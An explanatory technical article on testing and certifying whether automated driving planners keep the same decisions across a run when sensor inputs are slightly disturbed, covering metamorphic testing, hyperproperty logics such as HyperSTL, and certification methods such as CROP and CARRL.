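# Robustness of driving decisions across time steps under small disturbances

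## What the criterion requires and why it covers a whole scenario

An automated driving system is robust if small changes in what the vehicle senses, or in its surroundings, do not disrupt its driving. One test compares two runs of the same stretch of driving, one under ordinary conditions and one in which engineers add a small disturbance, such as a slightly darker camera image or a little sensor noise. The system passes if its choices in the two runs match at every instant.

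The *planner* is the part of the system that makes the choice. In a modular system such as Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving platform, the planner is a separate module that receives data on nearby objects and their predicted movements and works out a path among them. In an end-to-end system, a neural network goes straight from sensor data to driving decisions, so the whole network counts as the planner. An *action* is the planner's output at one instant, which may be a manoeuvre ("brake"), a number (a steering angle of 3 degrees) or a planned path for the next few seconds.

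A *scenario* is a stretch of driving from start to end, with its road, traffic and weather. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) records a scenario as a sequence of scenes, each holding the position, heading, speed and acceleration of every vehicle at one timestamp. A *time step* is an instant at which the planner receives an observation and chooses an action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, call the planner a policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines a policy as a function from states to actions and follows it over T steps.

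Write a(t) for the action at time step t of the original run and a′(t) for the action at the same step of the perturbed run. The criterion is then

a′(t) = a(t) for every t = 1, 2, …, T.

This is *strict agreement*. One mismatch fails the run, however long the run is and however brief the mismatch.

### Why testers compare two runs

Nobody has a list of the right actions for a scenario, so a tester can't use the more direct method of running it once and checking each action against the right one. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure for determining whether an output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues define the problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as the challenge of distinguishing, for a given input, the desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour.

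The oracle problem is severe in driving. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, give the example of a traffic light turning yellow as a vehicle approaches at high speed. Whether the vehicle should stop abruptly, continue or adjust its speed depends on the weather and on who else is nearby, and no specification written in advance will cover every case. Tian, Jana and colleagues point out in *DeepTest* (2017) that even a plain bend in an empty road has no single correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in validating driving systems.

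A second run avoids this difficulty. The tester may not know whether braking is right at step 40, but does know that a slight drop in image brightness should not change the decision. Such a rule is called a *metamorphic relation*. It specifies how the output should change, or that it should stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. The idea dates from 1998 and was first applied to ordinary programs. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of the original proposal, creates new test cases from ones the program has apparently passed, and needs no oracle to judge them. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program's output changes sign for −1.3 and stays the same for 1.3 + 2π.

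*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) splits each relation into an input relation and an output relation. The input relation defines how to make the second input from the first, for instance by brightening the image. The output relation defines how the two outputs should compare, and it need not be equality. If the tester mirrors the camera image left to right, the steering angle should change sign, and if the tester adds fog, Yousefizadeh and colleagues expect the speed to fall. Strict agreement is the output relation that requires equal outputs at each time step, so it suits only disturbances that should not change the action. Satisfying a relation does not guarantee correct behaviour, as Ayerdi and colleagues warn, since a planner that ignores a pedestrian in both runs passes.

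In 2017, Tian and colleagues stated the equality for a single pair of images, requiring the network to infer the same steering angle from a transformed image as from the original. The next year, Zhang and colleagues extended it to a whole drive by requiring that, for every image i in a recorded stream and every weather transformation τ in a given set, the network's output for τ(i) equal its output for i. This is probably the earliest published statement of agreement at every instant for driving, and it concerns only steering angles on recorded images. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues counted only differences above an error bound. They called the assumption of strict equality "too strong to be practical", since a minor change of angle may still be safe.

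Later definitions that cover a complete drive also allow some difference between the two runs. The one in *Decictor*, for example, requires only that the paths driven be equivalent. Strict agreement is best understood as the limiting case of these published definitions, in which no difference is allowed.

### Looser forms of the criterion

For example, a planner might have two actions, K for "keep speed" and B for "brake", and a disturbance might make it detect an obstacle one step late.

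| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | K | K | K | B | B | B | K | K | K | K |
| Perturbed run | K | K | K | K | B | B | B | K | K | K |

The two runs fail strict agreement because their actions differ at steps 4 and 7. But in both runs the vehicle brakes once, for three steps, so a tester may reasonably want a score that distinguishes this planner from one that never braked.

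The *agreement rate* is the share of time steps at which the actions match, here eight out of ten, or 80%. *DeepRoad* counts inconsistent images instead; dividing that count by the total number of images and subtracting the result from one gives an agreement rate. *CROP* (2021), which deals with mathematical proofs of robustness, uses a similar measure called the "certified ratio", the share of time steps at which the action provably cannot change under disturbances up to a given size. An agreement rate does not show which steps went wrong. If the perturbed run had kept speed at steps 4 and 5 and braked only at step 6, it would also have scored 80%, despite losing two thirds of the braking.

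The *first divergence*, the first time step at which the actions differ, is step 4. An engineer can start looking for the cause there.

With a *permitted time shift* of one step, the example meets the criterion, because each action in the original run matches the action one step later in the perturbed run. Yousefizadeh and colleagues allow for shifts through dynamic time warping, which pairs up the points of two time series to minimise the total squared difference, while keeping the points in order and matching the two starts and the two ends. They cap how far a point may move. They allow shifts because a vehicle stops at a slightly different moment if a pedestrian stands a little further off in the second run, and comparing the runs at identical times would show a fault where there is none. The size of the permitted shift should depend on how far the vehicle travels in that time. At 50 km/h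 a vehicle covers about 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so a planner that begins an emergency stop one such step late comes to rest 1.4 m further on, which may matter in front of a crossing but hardly matters on an empty road.

Continuous commands need a *tolerance*, because two steering angles computed from slightly different images will almost never be exactly equal. Planned paths need one even more, since two paths can differ a little everywhere and still amount to the same decision. Yousefizadeh and colleagues allow the tolerance to be either an absolute amount or a percentage of the original value. A percentage works well enough for speed, but it allows almost no variation in steering on a straight road, where the angle is close to zero. Tian and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, since a tight tolerance causes false alarms and a loose one misses faults. To balance the two,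 they compare the angle for the transformed image with the human-labelled angle for the original, and accept a squared error of up to λ times the network's usual mean squared error, where the tester chooses λ. This method needs a reference answer again, so it works only where someone has supplied the labels.

The result also depends on where the tolerance enters the calculation. Yousefizadeh and colleagues subtract it from the difference at each matched pair of points, then average over the "critical interval", the part of the run in which the relation should hold (for a pedestrian, the time when the pedestrian is close enough to matter). As they write the formula, a point inside the tolerance contributes a negative amount, so close agreement at some points can cancel a large disagreement elsewhere. For example, if the tolerance is 2 degrees and one step is out by 10 degrees while the other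 nine agree exactly, the average excess is (8 − 18)/10, or −1 degree, and the relation counts as satisfied. The same run would fail if the tolerance were applied to each step separately. If the tolerance and the permitted shift are zero and the critical interval covers the whole run, both methods require strict agreement in whatever quantity the tester compares.

*Plan steadiness* differs from all of these measures because it concerns a single run. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) measures the distance between the end-points of plans made at consecutive time steps, after adjusting them to refer to the same moment. The figure was 0.58 m for a simple rule-based planner and 3.65 m for the least steady learned one. The paper treats a low value as a sign of robustness. Steadiness is also useful in its own right, since plans that jump about can destabilise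 the controller that has to follow them, as *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) argues. But in the ten-step example both runs switch action exactly twice, so they are equally steady and the measure does not detect the late braking. Conversely, a planner that wavered in exactly the same way in both runs would be unsteady but show perfect agreement between them.

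### Why a single frame can mislead

At step 5 the output is B in both runs. A tester who disturbed only that frame and compared the two outputs would have reported no effect, and the same is true of seven of the other nine frames. Much of the work on checking neural networks nevertheless takes this approach. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, observe that most verification research examines single calls to a network, such as classifying an image, and ignores the sequence of decisions a planner makes.

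A small chance of a changed action at each time step becomes a large chance over a long run. Suppose a disturbance has a 1% chance of changing the action at any given step. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports a rate of ten steps a second for the thresholds that driving benchmarks use to score comfort. At that rate, a 20-second drive has 200 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that no action changes is 0.99^200, or about 0.134. Strict agreement therefore holds in roughly 13% of runs, although the agreement rate per step averages 99%.

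The pass rate depends heavily on the length of the run. The same planner would pass about 61% of five-second runs but only about 0.2% of one-minute runs, so a pass rate under strict agreement is hard to interpret without the number of steps. To pass 95% of the 20-second runs, the planner's decision could have only about a 1 in 3,900 chance of changing at each step.

Independence is a poor assumption for driving, though. Two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the next. Fog or a dirty lens persists for the whole run. Some planners also have memory. Chauffeur, one of the steering networks that Tian and colleagues tested, predicts each angle from features of the previous 100 images, so a single bad image can affect many outputs. Robustness can also vary with the situation. *CROP* tested policies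 on the video game Pong and found that the size of disturbance they could provably withstand rose and fell periodically during play, for every training method it compared. A driving planner may behave similarly, so that a smaller disturbance would change its decision in the few seconds before each junction than on an open road.

Clustering changes what a pass and a failure mean. If 1% of steps still change on average, but always in blocks of ten, a block begins about once in 1,000 steps. A 200-step run then has no changed steps with a probability of 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so passes become common. Each failure lasts a full second instead of a tenth of one, which is long enough to matter to the vehicle's speed and position. Tests on shuffled single frames could give the same 1% whether the changes are scattered or clustered, and only running the scenario in order can distinguish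 the two. Clustering also makes 200 matching steps weaker evidence than 200 separate tests, since the steps may cover only a handful of different situations.

Some testers deliberately discount a change that appears in only one frame. Ayerdi and colleagues' monitor compares each camera image with a transformed copy while the vehicle drives. It combines the last few scores, giving the most weight to the latest, so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm. Strict agreement makes no such allowance. Whether a single changed action does harm depends on how it affects the rest of the drive, which a comparison of frames does not measure.

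### Open-loop replay and closed loop

In *open-loop replay* the planner receives recorded data, which its actions cannot change. If it fails to brake at step 4, the recording at step 5 still shows the road as the original driver met it. In a *closed loop* the planner's actions move the vehicle, so the missed braking brings it to step 5 slightly faster and slightly further along. Every scene a driver meets in real traffic follows from earlier actions, including errors, so *Comfortably Stuck* considers the closed loop the more faithful measure of driving quality. Safety concerns largely confine closed-loop tests to simulation.

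Replay and closed-loop testing can overlap. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes between who controls the other traffic and where the planner's observations come from. In ordinary replay, the recording supplies both. In a typical closed loop, algorithms control the other vehicles and a simulator generates the view. *DriveE2E* combines the two approaches by having other vehicles follow recorded paths while the vehicle under test receives a simulated view. This makes two runs easier to compare because the surrounding traffic cannot react differently the second time, but it also means that the traffic does not react when it should.

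Replay is easy to run, and a tester can repeat it exactly. (Ayerdi and colleagues note that if the network has memory, the original and transformed inputs must each have their own copy of its internal state, or one run would contaminate the other.) Its weakness is that small differences in steering do not affect what the network sees next. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) tested steering networks both offline and in the closed loop. In one scenario the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but in the closed loop the vehicle drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. The offline and closed-loop results disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for three networks. For Chauffeur, the middle figure, that was 57 scenarios out of 90, and in all 57 the network had looked acceptable on the images and then strayed on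 the road. The opposite never happened. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already found the same one-sided pattern and the same cause, small errors that add up over time. Both studies measured error against a reference angle, not against a second run, so their percentages do not carry over to the criterion, although the way small errors add up does.

If the simulator is deterministic and the disturbance affects only the sensor readings, strict agreement prevents drift from building up undetected, whereas agreement within a tolerance does not. Both runs start from the same state. As long as the actions are identical, the vehicle moves identically, the other traffic responds identically, and the next observation differs only by the disturbance. The runs therefore stay together until the first divergence in actions. With a tolerance of half a degree, the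 steering could differ by that much at every step and still count as agreement. If nothing corrected it, a half-degree difference at the front wheels would carry a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase about 1.2 m sideways in two seconds at 50 km/h. A competent planner would notice and steer back, but the networks in the two studies show that this cannot be relied on.

Under strict agreement, replaying a drive that the planner itself produced therefore gives the same verdict as the closed loop. But most recordings come from human drivers, and for those the equivalence does not hold. Replay then scores the planner on situations that an expert got into, while a closed loop scores it on situations that it gets itself into. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this as the first of four reasons why replay and closed-loop results disagree.

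How well replay can substitute for closed-loop testing depends on the metric. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. The usual measure of distance from the expert's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores (−0.36, p = 0.43), whereas NAVSIM's composite score, which takes safety and progress into account, correlated at 0.90. According to the paper, this may be because small deviations grow into missed signals and blocked roads, but the correlations cannot establish the cause. Eight methods is also a small sample. When comparing two runs, the result is a reason to doubt that a small average difference between actions on recorded data implies similar driving.

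A closed-loop agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the step at which the runs first diverged. After that step, the vehicle is in a different place in each run, so the same time step no longer presents the same situation. For example, if the planner brakes late at step 4 in the perturbed run, it may be right to keep braking through step 7 because the vehicle is going faster, but this still counts as a mismatch. Some of the disagreement after the first divergence is therefore the planner recovering from its own earlier change.

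## The criterion written as a logical property of two runs

A rule such as "never exceed the speed limit" applies to each drive separately. If the limit is 50 km/h and the log of one drive shows 54 km/h at step 30, that log alone proves the violation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) collects 19 driving objectives and writes most of them as formulas that can be checked on a single drive. The formula for staying on the road is G(p(t) ⊆ R(t)), where G means "at every time step", p(t) is the patch of ground the vehicle covers and R(t) is the drivable area. The vehicle violates this rule if even one of its corners is outside the drivable area at any step.

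Proving a breach of strict agreement requires logs of both runs. Suppose planner P starts braking at step 4 in both the original and the perturbed run, and planner Q starts at step 5 in both, so both planners pass. Planner R starts at step 4 in the original run and at step 5 in the perturbed one, so it fails. R's original run is identical to P's, and its perturbed run is identical to Q's. A rule that judged runs one at a time would have to accept all the runs of P and Q, so it would also accept R.

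Computer scientists call a requirement on single runs a trace property, and one that relates several runs a *hyperproperty*. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) credits the term to Clarkson and Schneider in 2008 and counts robustness in the engineering sense among the older examples of hyperproperties. Strict agreement is a property of pairs of runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, a 2014 paper that introduced two logics for expressing hyperproperties, treats properties of pairs of runs as a separate class.

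Security researchers had long been working with almost the same requirement. Under noninterference, a secret input must have no effect on what an outsider can see. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) puts it this way: any two runs whose inputs match at every step, apart from the secret one, must have the same output at all times. If the disturbance takes the place of the secret and the action takes the place of the output, this becomes strict agreement. In HyperLTL, a logic that adds "for all runs" (∀) and "there is a run" (∃) to ordinary temporal logic, it is

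∀π ∀π′. G(s_π = s_π′) → G(a_π = a_π′)

where π and π′ are runs, s is everything the tester holds fixed and a is the action. The formula puts no limit on the disturbance. That is right for a password, but no camera-based planner could satisfy it, because a large enough disturbance hides the road.

### A formula with bounds

A version with a limit came out of the diesel emissions scandal, in which manufacturers' software cleaned the exhaust properly only under the conditions of the official test. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, start from a requirement called robust cleanness: a car that follows nearly the same speed profile as in the official test must emit nearly the same amount. They write it in HyperSTL, which extends signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about measured quantities such as speed, to several runs. For a system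 that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, their formulas reduce to

∀π₁ ∀π₂. Std(π₁) > 0 → [ (d_Out(π₁, π₂) − κ_o ≤ 0) W (d_In(π₁, π₂) − κ_i > 0) ]

The symbols carry over to driving as follows.

| Symbol | In a driving test |
|---|---|
| π₁, with Std(π₁) > 0 | The original run, which the tester has chosen as a reference |
| π₂ | The perturbed run |
| d_In | The difference between what the planner observes in the two runs at the same time step |
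| κ_i | The largest such difference that still counts as a small disturbance |
| d_Out | The difference between the two actions at that time step |
| κ_o | The tolerance |
| W ("weak until") | The left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or throughout if it never does |

*Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that the criterion allows significant differences in output only after significant differences in input. If the actions are manoeuvres, the tester can set d_Out to 0 for the same manoeuvre and 1 for different ones. Any κ_o below 1 then requires strict agreement for as long as the disturbance stays small. For steering angles, strict agreement corresponds to κ_o = 0.

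Subtracting one run's action from another's requires a logic in which a single elementary comparison can use values from both runs. An earlier version of HyperSTL let each comparison refer to only one run. Biewer and colleagues considered this insufficient, so their version can combine values from several runs. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) also allow this in *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties*, but they use the logic to choose a robot's route, for example one that keeps an observer from working out the destination too early.

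Suppose a tester replays the log of a car following another. The input is the measured gap and the action is the braking command. The limits are κ_i = 1 m and κ_o = 0.5 m/s².

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, original run (m) | 30.0 | 28.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Gap, perturbed run (m) | 30.4 | 28.6 | 26.5 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Difference in gap | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
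| Braking, original run (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Braking, perturbed run (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Difference in braking | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

This pair satisfies the formula. Through step 4 the gaps stay within 1 m of each other, so the braking must agree to within 0.5 m/s², and it does. At step 5 the gaps differ by 1.5 m, and the formula stops requiring the braking to agree. If the planner had braked at only 0.8 m/s² at step 4 of the perturbed run, the difference would have been 0.7 m/s² and the pair would have violated the formula there, whatever came later.

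A violation can also build up slowly. An example from Biewer and colleagues limits the difference between two runs to 1 for inputs and 2 for outputs. The inputs always differ by 0.5, but the outputs differ by 0.5, then 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6. The violation appears only at the fourth step, so a tester who stopped after three would have passed the system.

Software built for single-run rules can check the formula once the runs are combined into one record. When there are finitely many reference runs, Biewer and colleagues join them to the run under test, so that each time step holds the values from all of them. Half of the requirement then becomes an ordinary STL rule about the combined record. For a planner without randomness, checking that half is enough. To apply this to driving, the tester adds the original run's observations and actions as extra columns in the log of each perturbed run. A search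 program can then look for a disturbance that breaks the rule. The search works better if the tester limits it beforehand to disturbances within κ_i, since otherwise the program must also find the inputs to which the requirement applies.

### When the planner is free to differ

Without the "for as long as" condition, the formula would require the same braking for a gap of 5 m as for one of 22 m. At step 5 of the example, the car ahead appears 1.5 m closer than in the original run, so braking harder is reasonable.

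The release is permanent, however. By step 6 the gaps are again within 0.3 m of each other and the braking still differs by 1.0 m/s², yet the formula is satisfied. A single bad reading early in a drive would therefore permit any difference in braking after it. Biewer and colleagues also define a variant, func-cleanness, which sets a new limit at every step. The outputs may differ by at most f(d_In), where the tester chooses the function f. With f(x) = x, a gap error of 1 m allows a braking difference of up to 1 m/s². The example then passes the first five steps and fails at the sixth. This variant suits a planner without memory, but a planner that stores the earlier close reading may have good reason to still be braking hard.

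In a closed loop, the planner's own braking can make the criterion stop applying. If it brakes 0.5 m/s² less hard in the perturbed run, which the tolerance allows, the two positions differ by ½ × 0.5 × t² metres after t seconds. The difference reaches 1 m after two seconds, and from then on the formula no longer constrains its braking. The tester could prevent this by defining d_In to measure only the disturbance added from outside, but the planner would then have to keep braking similarly in both runs even when it is closer to the car in front in one of them. If the braking tolerance is zero, the problem does not arise in a deterministic simulator when the disturbance affects only the sensors.

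The formula also does not allow for a time shift. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2021) notes that HyperLTL, which moves through all runs at the same speed, suits only runs that line up perfectly. The paper proposes a logic that considers the order of events in each run but ignores their duration. This is too permissive for driving, because a planner that brakes after the crossing has the same sequence of actions as one that brakes before it. Allowing a time shift up to a cap would be stricter than this logic but looser than the formula.

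### Runs that differ by chance

Two runs may differ even without a disturbance, because some planners choose partly at random and other road users vary from run to run. Biewer and colleagues' full formulas handle this with a third run, introduced by "there is". Every behaviour the system can show in the original run must have a close match among those it can show under the disturbance, and vice versa. The condition depends only on which behaviours are possible, not on how likely they are. A planner that brakes for a pedestrian in 99% of original runs and 1% of perturbed runs would satisfy it, because braking and not braking are both possible in either case.

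Robustness Temporal Logic, which Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini introduced in *RobTL* (CONCUR 2024), takes the probabilities into account. It describes a system by its *evolution sequence*, which gives the probability distribution over the system's possible states at each time step. A perturbation p changes the state at chosen steps and so produces a second sequence. The basic formula, Δ(exp, p) ≤ η, holds when the distance exp between the two sequences is at most η.

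To measure the distance, the tester first defines a penalty function ρ, which scores each state from 0 (as desired) to 1. The distance from one state to another is the increase in penalty, or zero if the penalty falls. The Wasserstein distance extends this to distributions by taking the smallest average increase over all ways of pairing the states of one distribution with those of the other. For example, let the penalty at step 40 be 0 if the planner brakes and 1 if it does not. If the planner brakes in 98% of original runs and 90% of perturbed runs, the distance is 0.08, which meets a limit of 0.1 but not one of 0.05. If the disturbance made the planner brake more often, the distance would be zero, so a tester who also wants to detect improvements has to measure in both directions.

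Comparing the distributions of decisions at each step separates the effect of a disturbance from ordinary variation, which a single pair of runs cannot do, but it does not compare individual runs. If a planner brakes at random half the time, with or without the disturbance, the distance is zero, although two independent runs would disagree at that step half the time. Because each distribution covers only one step, the comparison also cannot distinguish a planner that brakes steadily in half its runs from one that switches braking on and off in all of them, unless the state includes some history.

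The program estimates the distances from simulated runs and gives each a confidence interval. If the limit η falls inside the interval, the verdict is "unknown" instead of true or false, and the tester may need more runs. Castiglioni and colleagues tried the method on a model of a cooled engine, not on a vehicle. An attacker lowered the temperature readings by up to 1.5 degrees for 100 steps, which delayed the cooling. On scales from 0 to 1, the warning level rose by no more than 0.06, while the stress on the engine rose by at least 0.45. The result depends heavily on the penalty function, because a tester who compared only the warnings would have found near agreement while the engine was being damaged.

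### Two other uses of the word "robustness"

In signal temporal logic, "robustness" usually means a number that describes one run and one rule. If the limit is 50 km/h and the vehicle's top speed in a run is 47, the run's robustness is 3, and a top speed of 54 gives −4. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) interprets the size of this number as a radius around the run, within which every other run also satisfies the rule, or also violates it. The paper uses robustness to search for "glancing" cases, with values near zero, where the vehicle collides at very low speed and a slightly different response might have avoided the collision.

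*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes the same number as the amount of noise that can be added to a signal before the verdict changes. That noise is added to the finished record of the drive and never reaches the planner, so a margin of 3 km/h does not show how much a slightly darker camera image would change the speed. Biewer and colleagues use the word "robustness" in both senses, since their search program minimises the STL number for the robust cleanness formula. For the pair of runs in the table, that number is 0.2, the smallest remaining margin on braking before the obligation ends.

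A planner can also be called robust if it still meets a specification when conditions change. In *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define a controller's robustness as the largest set of deviations, such as a heavier vehicle or a sensor error, under which every run satisfies a given STL rule. To avoid confusion, they rename the STL number the "STL satisfaction value". If the speed limit is 50 km/h and the top speed is 47 km/h in the original run and 49 km/h in the perturbed one, the satisfaction values are 3 and 1. The planner is robust against that disturbance in their sense, but the two runs fail strict agreement on speed.

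This definition allows the controller to respond differently as long as it keeps the rule, and a heavier vehicle may require a different response. Unlike strict agreement, it requires the tester to be able to write the rule down. For adaptive cruise control, the rule was to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 random deviations in each of three trials. A controller trained by reinforcement learning broke the rule under 23, 17 and 15 of the deviations, and a conventional controller broke it under 0, 1 and 0.

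## Proofs that no small disturbance changes the action

A *certificate* is a proof that no disturbance within a stated bound changes the action, or changes it by more than a stated amount. Testing, by contrast, checks only one disturbance per perturbed run, so even a thousand runs leave out almost all the ways to darken an image or add noise to a distance reading.

The basic definition concerns a single state. Bastani and colleagues call a policy π ε-robust at a state s₀ if

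π(s) = π(s₀) for every s with ‖s − s₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖s − s₀‖∞ is the largest change in any one component of the state, so every number the planner receives may change by up to ε at the same time. Suppose a planner receives the gap to the car ahead in metres and the closing speed in metres per second. It brakes if the gap is below 25 m or the closing speed is above 8 m/s, and otherwise keeps its speed. At a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, it keeps its speed. It would brake if the gap shrank by more than 5 m or the closing speed rose by more than 2 m/s. The smaller of these margins sets the limit, so the planner is robust at this state up to ε = 2.

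This planner is a small decision tree, a program that chooses an action by checking values against a series of thresholds. For a larger tree, Bastani and colleagues solve a short optimisation problem for each branch that ends in a different action, to find the nearest state that follows that branch. The smallest of these distances is the largest ε for which the tree is robust. For a 769-node tree that played the video game Pong, this took under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. For a neural network playing the same game, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

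Finding ε exactly therefore takes a lot of computation for neural networks, and most later methods compute a lower bound instead. This bound is safe to rely on, but it may be smaller than the true value, so the action may be stable even in a state the method fails to certify.

### From one state to a whole run

Certificates for single states can prove strict agreement over a whole run. The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, that the disturbance affects only what the planner observes, and that the planner has no memory. Let s(t) and s′(t) be the true states at step t of the original and perturbed runs. Suppose every state of the original run has a certificate for disturbances up to ε.

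1. Both runs start in the same state, so s′(1) = s(1).
2. If s′(t) = s(t), the planner in the perturbed run observes something within ε of s(t). The certificate at s(t) then guarantees that a′(t) = a(t).
3. The same action in the same state leads to the same next state, so s′(t+1) = s(t+1), and the argument returns to line 2.

By induction, the two runs are identical to the end. *CROP* makes this argument using the *certified radius*, the size of disturbance up to which a state has a certificate. No action changes if the disturbance is smaller than the smallest radius in the run. If the radii are 0.9, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.8, the whole run has a radius of 0.05.

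The tester needs only one certificate per step of the original run, even though there are infinitely many possible perturbed runs. The proof holds even if an adversary picks each disturbance after seeing everything that came before. But it covers only one starting state, so a vehicle that starts 10 cm to the left needs a new set of certificates.

The induction fails if the disturbance changes the scene itself. If a pedestrian really stands half a metre further away, the runs start in different states and line 1 is false. The planner may still choose the same first action, but the difference between the states can then grow beyond ε. A wet road makes line 3 false instead, because the same braking command slows the vehicle less.

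Line 2 fails if the planner stores information from each image. The actions in the two runs may match at step 5 while the stored information differs, and that difference can change the action at step 6. The certificate must therefore cover everything the planner has stored. Chauffeur has a memory of 100 images, so its certificate must prove that the output stays the same when all 100 are disturbed at once.

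Random traffic is easier to handle in a simulator, where the random seed can be fixed. *CROP* did this for its Atari games, so that the same actions always produced the same events. But a proof for one seed does not cover a different seed, under which another car might pull out.

Continuous commands such as steering angles are harder to certify over time, because a certificate can only limit how much they change. Even a small change puts the vehicle in a slightly different place, so the next certificate has to cover both the disturbance and the displacement. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that the uncertainty compounds over time because the network's outputs influence its next inputs. If the possible displacement starts at 1 cm and grows by half at each step, it exceeds half a metre after ten steps. Engineers can still compute all the states the vehicle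 might reach and check that none of them is dangerous, but this doesn't prove that the vehicle takes the same actions as it would without the disturbance.

A single missing certificate can also remove the guarantee for most of a run. Suppose 199 of 200 steps have certificates, and the exception is step 3. *CROP*'s certified ratio is then 99.5%, but the proof guarantees unchanged actions only at steps 1 and 2. If the action changes at step 3, the perturbed run may never visit the states to which the remaining certificates apply.

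### Choosing the best action under the worst disturbance

A vehicle must act even when its decision has no certificate. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) therefore changes how the planner chooses an action. Its method, CARRL, uses a trained network that estimates each action's *Q-value*, the total future reward expected after taking that action. An ordinary planner takes the action with the highest Q-value for the state it observes. CARRL instead computes a lower limit on each action's Q-value across all states within ε of the observation, and takes the action with the highest limit.

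For example, a vehicle might observe a pedestrian near its path.

| Action | Q-value at the observed position | Range over all positions within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| Brake | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

An ordinary planner keeps its speed because that has a value of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for braking. CARRL compares the lowest value each action could have, which is 0.60 for braking and 0.30 for keeping speed, so it brakes. Its certificate is an upper bound on the value the vehicle loses by not knowing the pedestrian's true position. Here the best action could be worth at most 0.90 and braking is worth at least 0.60, so the loss is at most 0.30. The bound depends on the network's Q-values being correct, which Everett and colleagues assume.

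The certificate does not guarantee that the action stays the same. A slightly different reading shifts the set of positions that CARRL accounts for, and the lower limit for keeping speed might then be the higher one. A planner that uses CARRL can therefore fail strict agreement even though each choice has a guarantee.

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation where a vehicle moved at a constant 1 m/s and had to avoid one other moving agent. The vehicle could choose among 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees to either side. An adversary shifted the measured position of the other agent. Collisions became rarer as ε increased, and the average reward rose until ε reached about 0.1. Above about 0.2, the reward dropped sharply because the vehicle had become too cautious. In one run with ε = 2.0, it moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its readings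 contained no noise. The extra calculation took little time, raising the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds.

### Averaging over noise

In 2021, *CROP* returned to the question of whether the action changes, using a smoothed version of the planner. At each step, the program adds random noise to many copies of the observation, averages the Q-values for each action across the copies, and takes the action with the highest average. These averages change only gradually as the observation changes, so an action whose average is clearly the highest will still be chosen under disturbances up to some size.

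Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the possible values run from 0 to 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the disturbance, the square root of the sum of its squared components. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.80 and q₂ = 0.60, the radius is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about 0.029. More noise makes the averages steadier but also brings them closer together. If doubling σ moved them to 0.72 and 0.66, the radius would fall to about 0.017. The best amount of noise depends on the planner and the task.

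The certificate applies only to the smoothed planner, so the vehicle has to use that planner to drive. Each decision used 10,000 noisy copies and took between 2 and 9 seconds on the machines used for *CROP*, which is too slow for a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second.

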